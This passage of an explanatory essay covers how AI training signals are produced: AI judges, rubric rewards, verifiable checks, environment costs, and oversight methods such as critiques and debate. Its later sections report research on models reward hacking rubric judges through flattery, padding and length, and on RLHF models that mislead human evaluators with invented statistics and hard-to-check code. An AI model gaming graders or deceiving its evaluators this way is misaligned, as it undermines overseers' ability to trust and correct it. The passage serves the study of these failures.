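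But a judge doesn't have to know more than the policy to be useful. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, the judge and the initial policy were the same model, yet people preferred the trained version's conversation to the SFT model's 66% of the time. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that a judge with 125 million parameters was nearly as good as one with 8 billion for training a model with 1.3 billion. These results are encouraging for everyday helpfulness, but the tests probably depended little on specialised knowledge, since a model with 125 million parameters has hardly any.

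### Sending people the doubtful pairs

Xu and colleagues' solution is to ask people only about the pairs that a judge has probably mislabelled. A language model first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The developer then calculates, for each pair,

$$\Delta = r_{\text{labelled winner}} - r_{\text{labelled loser}}$$

If Δ is large and positive, the label fits the pattern the reward model learned from the rest of the data. A value near zero means the reward model found no clear reason for the label, and a strongly negative value means the label contradicts the pattern. The method keeps the labels with high values, automatically reverses those with the most negative values, and sends people a batch with values just above the cutoff for reversal. It then trains a new reward model, giving each human label four times the usual weight and leaving out many of the doubtful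 AI labels. The whole process is then repeated.

On Anthropic's conversations, labelling 6% of the data by hand raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used the resulting reward models to label the full datasets and trained policies on them with DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won against the SFT model:

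| Labels used in training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The choice of which examples humans labeled clearly mattered. *Human or Synthetic?* added human comparisons without checking whether the synthetic labels needed correcting, which may explain why its mixtures failed.

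The saving is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Xu and colleagues hired no new annotators. They used labels from existing datasets, revealing each one when the method selected it. Before that, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed the 20% to 25% that conflicted with its predictions. This correction relied on the full set of labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer who paid for only 6% of the labels couldn't correct them this way, so they would be noisier. Targeting doesn't always help, either. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which comments to label next, and none was reliably better than choosing at random.

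The method can also miss a mistake that the judge makes consistently. If the judge misreads a rule of tax law the same way every time, the reward model learns the misreading as part of the pattern. The affected pairs then get high values of Δ and look easy, and people check less than 0.1% of the data in that high-Δ region.

Even so, the potential saving on expert work is large. At $3,000 each, 100,000 expert comparisons would cost $300 million, while 6% of them would cost $18 million. The actual cost of that 6% would be higher, because the pairs left for the experts would be the difficult ones, which take longer and need more opinions.

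Experts can also provide more information about each pair they read, for example by highlighting faults for a model to correct, as CH-Wang and colleagues proposed. This produces extra training pairs, but their number mattered less than their quality. Using only 277 of the 1,303 edited pairs, to match the number of ordinary comparisons, lowered the trained model's Elo rating by 14 points, leaving it 155 points above the model trained on ordinary comparisons. Most of the benefit seems to come from pairs in which one answer corrects a fault a person pointed out. A developer could get much of that benefit by asking an expert for the few most serious faults.

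A developer who lets a model label everything still needs some human labels to measure how often the model is wrong. Having experts label 400 randomly chosen pairs at $3,000 each would cost $1.2 million. If the experts' labels are correct and the model is right about 80% of the time, the developer could use that sample to estimate the model's accuracy to within roughly four percentage points. A random sample also includes pairs that the model labels incorrectly with high confidence, which a search for doubtful labels would tend to miss.

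## Using expert time once: rubrics and automatic checks

Each of those 400 expert labels would apply to only one pair of answers. If experts instead write a test, such as an answer key or a rubric, software can use it to grade as many answers as the policy writes. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's founder calls ways of measuring success the most valuable kind of data. He compares the poets he hires at $150 an hour to a professor who writes a marking scheme for essays. Mercor sells this work, but the number of answers that one test can grade supports his claim.

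Suppose an expert who earns $125 an hour spends four hours writing a rubric, for a total of $500. If a model uses the rubric to grade 320 answers, the expert's time costs $1.56 per answer, not counting compute. Having the expert grade the answers directly, at half an hour each, would cost $62.50 per answer and $20,000 in total, so the rubric is cheaper from the ninth answer on.

The saving depends on how often developers reuse the rubric. The 320 answers could be, for example, 64 from each of five training runs. With only 16 answers per run, the cost rises to $6.25 per answer. If the developer uses the rubric in just one run of 16 answers, the cost is $31.25 per answer, half the price of direct grading. The comparison also holds only if the rubric gives the same grades the expert would have given.

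### Rewards that a program can compute

Grading is most reliable when a program can do it. The developer collects problems with known answers and has the policy write several answers to each one. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the policy's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the successful answers more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known use of these verifiable rewards. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and skipped SFT because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer could earn two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Neither depended on the quality of the reasoning. GRPO used these rewards to update the model. If four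 of the 16 answers were correct and all 16 had the right format, each correct answer would get an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers also grew longer, and it started to check its work and try other approaches, although no annotator had written demonstrations of this.

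The run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, so software graded about 5.3 million answers. A person spending one minute on each would have needed almost 89,000 hours.

This model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, more fine-tuning, and a reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons that another of its models had labelled. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer training could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. The program-checked rewards had stayed reliable for more than 10,000 steps.

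DeepSeek concludes that reasoning ability depends on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation, not on large-scale human annotation. The result supports this for mathematics and programming, but only for a model that already has some skill, because, as *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) points out, a model that never succeeds gets no learning signal. R1's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the run benefited from other people's earlier work.

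For V4, its 2026 successor, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in different fields with SFT and GRPO, then combined their skills by training a single model to match the specialists on answers the single model had generated. The data vendor Kili Technology reports that V4 still needed rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify. When a program can check every task, developers can leave out the reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning to avoid a reward model, whose errors could dominate the training signal.

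### Tests that experts had already written

Another advantage of programming is that programmers write tests for their own projects. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) explains how SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, turns this work into training material. Its software starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and looks for ones that fixed a described problem and came with tests. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes afterwards, and the fix breaks nothing else. Fewer than 5% of the proposed changes make it through, which leaves 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train an earlier model, V3.2.

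A laboratory that mines public code pays to filter it but not for the programmers' original work. Most professions produce nothing comparable. A law firm's archive contains thousands of finished contracts but no program for distinguishing good ones from bad. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories have to hire contractors in such fields to write both the tasks and the tests.

### Grading against a rubric

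HealthBench is the best-known large set of expert rubrics. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation and 180 per physician. A language model checks each answer against these criteria, so testing a new model requires no further work from the physicians.

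Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training. In the simplest version of their method, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical quantity) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. One calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it, while the other recommends 150 mEq in two sentences and explains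 the danger of giving more.

| Criterion | Weight | Recommends 780 mEq | Recommends 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
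| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

The second answer scores only slightly higher, although the first recommends more than five times the safe dose. A physician comparing the two would hardly call them close. Under the rubric, a fatal mistake loses an answer only a few points, which it can make up with correct arithmetic.

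Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which lets the judge weigh a dangerous dose more heavily. This version did best overall. It produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA's hardest questions, compared with training on a judge's scores without a rubric.

The researchers then compared several ways of using HealthBench's expert material. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

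| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Expert answers were much more useful as a source of grading criteria than as text to copy. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model derived from reference answers, so an expert may only need to write or approve one good answer, which a model could then turn into a checklist. That would take less time than the four hours assumed above.

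I am cautious about the exact scores, however. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards during training and graded the results, which favours a policy that has learned to produce answers this particular model scores highly. The improvement on GPQA is safer evidence because those questions are multiple choice. It is also unclear how much the experts contributed. In a separate test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%. GPT-4o may have been able to answer most of these health questions unaided, which it wouldn't be for harder ones.

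### What tasks and environments cost

Developers also train models to act, for example by editing a spreadsheet or booking a flight. This training requires an environment, which is the software and files the model works with, and tasks, each with an instruction and a grader. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups about prices.

Several interviewees put the price of a task at between $200 and $2,000. In rare cases, a complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 replica that supports 300 tasks would add $1,000 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as a shared licence.

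At $125 an hour, $2,000 would pay for 16 hours of an expert's time, or fewer after the supplier takes its share. So an expert-made task can cost as much as a single expert comparison of outputs near expert level, but the developer can reuse the task for hundreds of attempts.

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that laboratories should pay even more for tasks. They expected that within a year, one attempt at a task would use about 500,000 tokens, which would cost $7.50 at the $15 per million tokens that xAI then charged for Grok 4's output. With 64 attempts per run and five runs, each task would use $2,400 of computing. They argue that a laboratory spending this much on training would waste most of it by using tasks that cost only $100.

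Their company, Mechanize, builds and sells such tasks, but the argument should still be judged on its merits. Suppose a laboratory can choose between a $200 task and a $2,000 one, and would spend $2,400 on computing for either. The total costs are then $2,600 and $4,400. Although the second task's price is ten times as high, it is worth buying if it teaches the model at least 1.7 times as much.

The result depends on the computing estimate, which may be too high. Erdil and colleagues take the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1's training, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16, which reduces the $2,400 to $600. The price of Grok 4 also includes xAI's margin. Erdil and colleagues count the full price because a laboratory could sell the same computing to customers, but this holds only if customers would buy it. If the computing costs a third of that price, the $600 falls to $200, and the $2,000 task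 would have to teach 5.5 times as much as the cheap one.

Longer attempts, or more of them, would raise the estimate again. If each attempt took two million tokens, the estimate would return to $2,400 even with 16 attempts at Grok 4's full price. Hard tasks need more attempts. A model that succeeds 2.5% of the time has only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, and about an 80% chance in 64. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that models solve at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

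Environments still seem to take a small share of laboratories' research budgets. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 at about $19 billion. These figures are for different companies, but the gap between them is large.

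### Errors in tests and answer keys

A mistake in a test affects every answer the test grades, whereas an expert's mistake in one comparison produces only one bad label. People checked the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release to avoid this problem. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole set is lower because OpenAI chose tasks it suspected were flawed, but these 82 or so tasks alone make up 16% of the 500.

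Similar errors occur in mathematics. Specialists wrote the problems in FrontierMath, yet Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. Researchers examine benchmarks like these two in public for years. Few outsiders see the tasks that laboratories buy for training, so those may well contain more mistakes.

Random errors do limited damage. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a fraction a of correct answers and wrongly accepts a fraction b of incorrect ones. Correct answers then earn 1 − a on average and incorrect ones earn b, so the advantage of being correct is

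$$1 - a - b$$

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so the training signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) goes further, arguing that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards.

This reasoning doesn't cover errors that follow a pattern. If an answer key gives 270 where the right answer is 538, every correct solution to that problem scores zero. If one of 16 attempts reaches 270 by mistake, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, more than twice what each correct answer got when four out of 16 succeeded. Similarly, a test that accepts only one style of solution will teach the model that style. The policy makes thousands of attempts, so it can find and learn any regular mistake in the grader.

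### How models learn to satisfy the grader

Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as their main worry about quality. A model asked to fix a bug might search the web for the solution, or look through later versions of the code, where a programmer has already fixed it. One founder said a grader needs many rounds of checking before it can withstand such tricks. With rubrics, the policy can instead influence the judge through what it writes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and padding among the usual methods.

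Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to apply the rubrics. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three other models.

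| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training: medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the three models before training: science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that all three rejected: medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credit that all three rejected: science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Best HealthBench score, medical training | 29.3%, then a decline | 31.6%, at the end of training |

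Before training, a judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, but by the end, roughly two thirds of the new credit it gave in medicine was wrong by the panel's standard. Its initial accuracy was a poor guide to how it would perform once a policy had trained against it. This also casts doubt on the scores in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where GPT-4o-mini was used in the same role.

Most of the judges' mistakes were simple. In about a third of them, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for an answer that had only one. In about a fifth, the judge gave credit for an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, about a seventh as often. An expert could prevent some of these mistakes by splitting a compound criterion in two, which takes little extra time.

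Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the gap between its probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking or began to grow in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, even though the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

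Problems remained even with a better judge. After medical training with the strong judge, the three leading models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without rubrics. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

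The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. About 90% of their weight went to facts, disclaimers or formatting that should appear, and less than 9% to errors or other content that should not. A policy can earn most of the points by writing long answers that mention everything, even if some of it is false. Nobody can list every false statement that an answer about chest pain might contain, though it is easy to list ten facts that belong in it.

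This evidence is limited because all the final judges were models, each setting had only one training run, and software generated the rubrics. Physicians might write better rubrics, but the criteria they wrote for HealthBench show a milder version of the same imbalance, with 76% of the weight on things an answer should include.

Experts with limited time could spend more of it writing criteria for mistakes an answer must avoid. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing such criteria from model-written rubrics made no difference to the score, and suspected that models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter. A specialist who has seen patients harmed by a particular error may be much better at it. Developers can also combine methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which using program checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked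 better than using either alone.

Tests eventually stop being useful, as comparisons do, but each test grades many more answers before then. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the model's success rate reaches about 70%.

### Work that neither method grades well

Creative writing is the clearest case of work that is hard to score with rubrics or automatic checks. DeepSeek says it could not build a dependable reward for it, and that for tasks without a reliable signal it used human-written training data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The economist Tyler Cowen, interviewing Foody, raised Kant's idea that taste is what a rubric cannot capture. Foody replied that people with taste could choose between pairs of answers instead. That may work, but it again requires paying people to judge answers one at a time.

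Part of this difficulty exists even in programming. Solutions that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how easy they are for other engineers to maintain. A rubric can include a criterion for well-organised code, but the judge then needs the engineering judgement that the tests were meant to replace.

Work is also hard to grade when its results take a long time to appear. A company may not know for five years whether a strategy was good, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. An expert can write a rubric for the plan itself, but the policy will learn to write plans that satisfy the rubric, whether or not they would succeed.

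Both methods also require someone to know enough about the right answer to write the test. Some problems require little such knowledge. For example, a program can confirm that a proposed factor divides a large number even if nobody knew the factor beforehand. But a tax lawyer who misunderstands a new rule will write the mistake into the rubric, and a model that interprets the rule correctly will lose points for it.

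## When people cannot tell which answer is better

Extra votes stop helping once judges are wrong more often than right. Training for human approval can make them wrong that often, because it rewards the policy for any answer judges accept, correct or not.

### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide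 whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

The researchers designed the rewards to imitate human judgement. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

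| Before and after RLHF | Reading, reward from similar verdicts | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' mistakes on all answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. In the first column, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, so coin flips would have been more accurate. If their mistakes were independent and every question were equally hard, a majority vote of 17 such evaluators would be right only about a quarter of the time.

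The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first one. Its programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. On the reading task, the trained model contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence. For example, it made up statistics in an argument about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

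Looking inside the model didn't help either. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that almost perfectly identifies flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on their own model's mistakes.

A developer could have fixed this failure by paying people to read for longer, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit. But the three-minute limit stands in for a gap in ability, which extra time would not close.

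### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that errors in the training set-up may explain much of the result. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that the code cut each story to 482 tokens during reinforcement learning, about a tenth of the average passage, so the policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward models were never given the story. The policy could therefore do little except guess and make the guess sound good.

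They repeated the training for one of the three settings, the reading task with general preferences. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer policy model that could read it, and let the policy reason before answering. This time, true accuracy rose along with the reward. In a second run, they kept the new policy model and its reasoning but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy was much lower than with the full stories but didn't decline during training, so the older model or its lack of reasoning must also have contributed to the original result.

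Chandna and colleagues found that the software had cut off the endings of about 30% of the programming problems because they were too long, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human evaluators. They don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say that many training systems cut long texts short, and that they hid the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The evaluators' figures are still good evidence that people can become worse than chance at judging a persuasive model, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces one.

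### Critiques that point to the fault

Checking a suspected fault usually takes less skill than finding it. An engineer may read a long program without noticing a bug, then confirm it within a minute once someone points out the input that makes the program crash. A developer can therefore train a model to critique an answer and have the annotator check the critiques before judging the answer.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead them. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they also wrote better critiques.

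OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that, for naturally occurring bugs in model-written code, annotators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

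Invented faults become a bigger problem as the policy improves. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious mistake, and a critic catches eight of them but also invents a fault in 18 of the 90 sound answers. An expert then has to examine 26 answers instead of 100, which saves a lot of time but misses two mistakes. If only two of the 100 answers are faulty and the critic's error rates stay the same, more than nine in ten of its reports will be false. An expert can dismiss these, but a judge who can't check them may reject about 20 good answers.

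Judges may also trust the critic too much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer inappropriately to an AI system when they believe it knows more than they do, which is when a developer would want its help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps, using language models in every role. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the first model defended its own answer without a critic. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

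The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failed pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without verifying them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible.

Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The rate of these mistakes fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a developer could get most of the benefit from one critique.

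### Two models arguing before a judge

If training rewards a critic for every fault the judge believes, the critic will learn to invent convincing faults. Debate lets an opposing model respond. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers, and training rewards whichever model the judge believes.

Suppose two models disagree about whether a company owes tax on a sale, and the full argument runs to 50 pages. The honest model can point to the page where its opponent's reasoning goes wrong, perhaps because a rule took effect a year later than the opponent claims. The judge then only has to check the date. If refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, both models should learn that honest arguments win. The method can fail when neither the honest model nor the judge can find the flaw in an argument, such as a small error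 in a long calculation.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software checked whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single adviser who was assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with no help.

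The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model judged most convincing. Language models acting as judges then reached more accurate verdicts after debates, but less accurate ones after conversations with a single adviser. Debates improved when both sides were more persuasive because the side defending the correct answer gained more.

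Access to the story may explain much of this success. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser assigned an answer to defend on every task, and it beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see. When both sides had the same information, debate improved little or not at all on the judge's own answer. An expert annotator who can't follow a proof needs a different kind of help from one who lacks a document and can benefit from a quotation.

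A newer trial gave neither side a hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again.

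| Judges | After a debate | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People who could not see the story (Khan and colleagues) | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Language models that could not see the story (Khan and colleagues) | 48% → 76% | 48% → 54% |
| People new to the subject (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
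| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 84.8% → 90.4% | Not tested |

The first figure in each cell is accuracy without help. For Carro and colleagues, it differs between the last two columns because separate groups judged the debates and the advisers.

People who are right 57.6% of the time still make poor annotators. By the approximation used earlier, a developer would need about 70 of them, all making independent mistakes, for the majority vote to be 90% accurate. At 41.3%, the accuracy without the debate, no number of votes would have been enough. The debate made it possible to get reliable labels from these judges, but only at great expense.

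Small groups did better when the researchers combined their votes and gave more weight to confident judges. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. Confidence was a useful guide to which labels to keep. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of the total.

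The results for weaker language models were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, though the drop could have been chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who hope to replace human judges with models can't assume that debates will help the models just because they help people.

### Debate as a training method

In all these trials, the debaters were models that received no further training. Training them to win debates could make them more honest or better at fooling the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using mathematics problems. They knew the answers but did not use them in training. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the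 fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level through many more training steps. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without known correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

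This worked only after the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic's answers grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

Length also matters when the judge is a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports a series of experiments that set AI systems against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Each tried to change people's views on British political issues in a text conversation. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

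The systems won by making more claims. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy seemed to matter little to the listeners, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had made things up.

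This is a serious warning about relying on a single AI adviser, but a weaker objection to debate. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, and political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong. In a debate, an opponent of equal ability can challenge false claims that a listener would miss. The 100-word turns in Carro and colleagues' debates also removed some of the advantage of saying more.

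However, a word limit can put a true answer at a disadvantage if it takes longer to explain than a plausible error. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limit could stop a critic from making a useful argument clearly. For example, a tax lawyer who has 150 words to explain an exception to an exception may lose to an opponent who states only the general rule.

### Learning more than the labels contain

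Instead of improving the labels, a developer can train a strong model on them and hope that it performs better than the weaker supervisor that produced them. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation. It can happen because the strong model has already learned a great deal in pretraining. If most labels reward correct answers and the mistakes follow no simple pattern, choosing the correct answer may be easier to learn than a rule that reproduces every mistake.

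Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, measured the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained model} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The strong ceiling is the score the same strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the trained model scores 74%, the result is (74 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.7. A value of 0 means the model only matched its supervisor, and 1 means it scored as well as it would have with correct labels.

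Burns and colleagues used small language models as supervisors. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 could come close to GPT-3.5's performance when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, if training encouraged it to keep its own confident predictions when they conflicted with those labels. The results were much worse for reward modelling, the task that matters most for RLHF, where ordinary fine-tuning usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. In the example above, the score would be 62% instead of 74%.

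In a 2026 debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver reached 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked its answers, which they treated as the ceiling. Debate reached 74.7%, recovering about 45% of the gap.

If the gap is measured instead from the judge's own score on the problems, 66.7%, training without a critic recovers 56% of it and debate recovers 76%. The solver therefore outperformed the judge even without a critic. But both percentages use peak accuracy, and a developer could not have identified the peak without the correct answers. Only the debate run stayed near its peak.

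### Labels from easier problems

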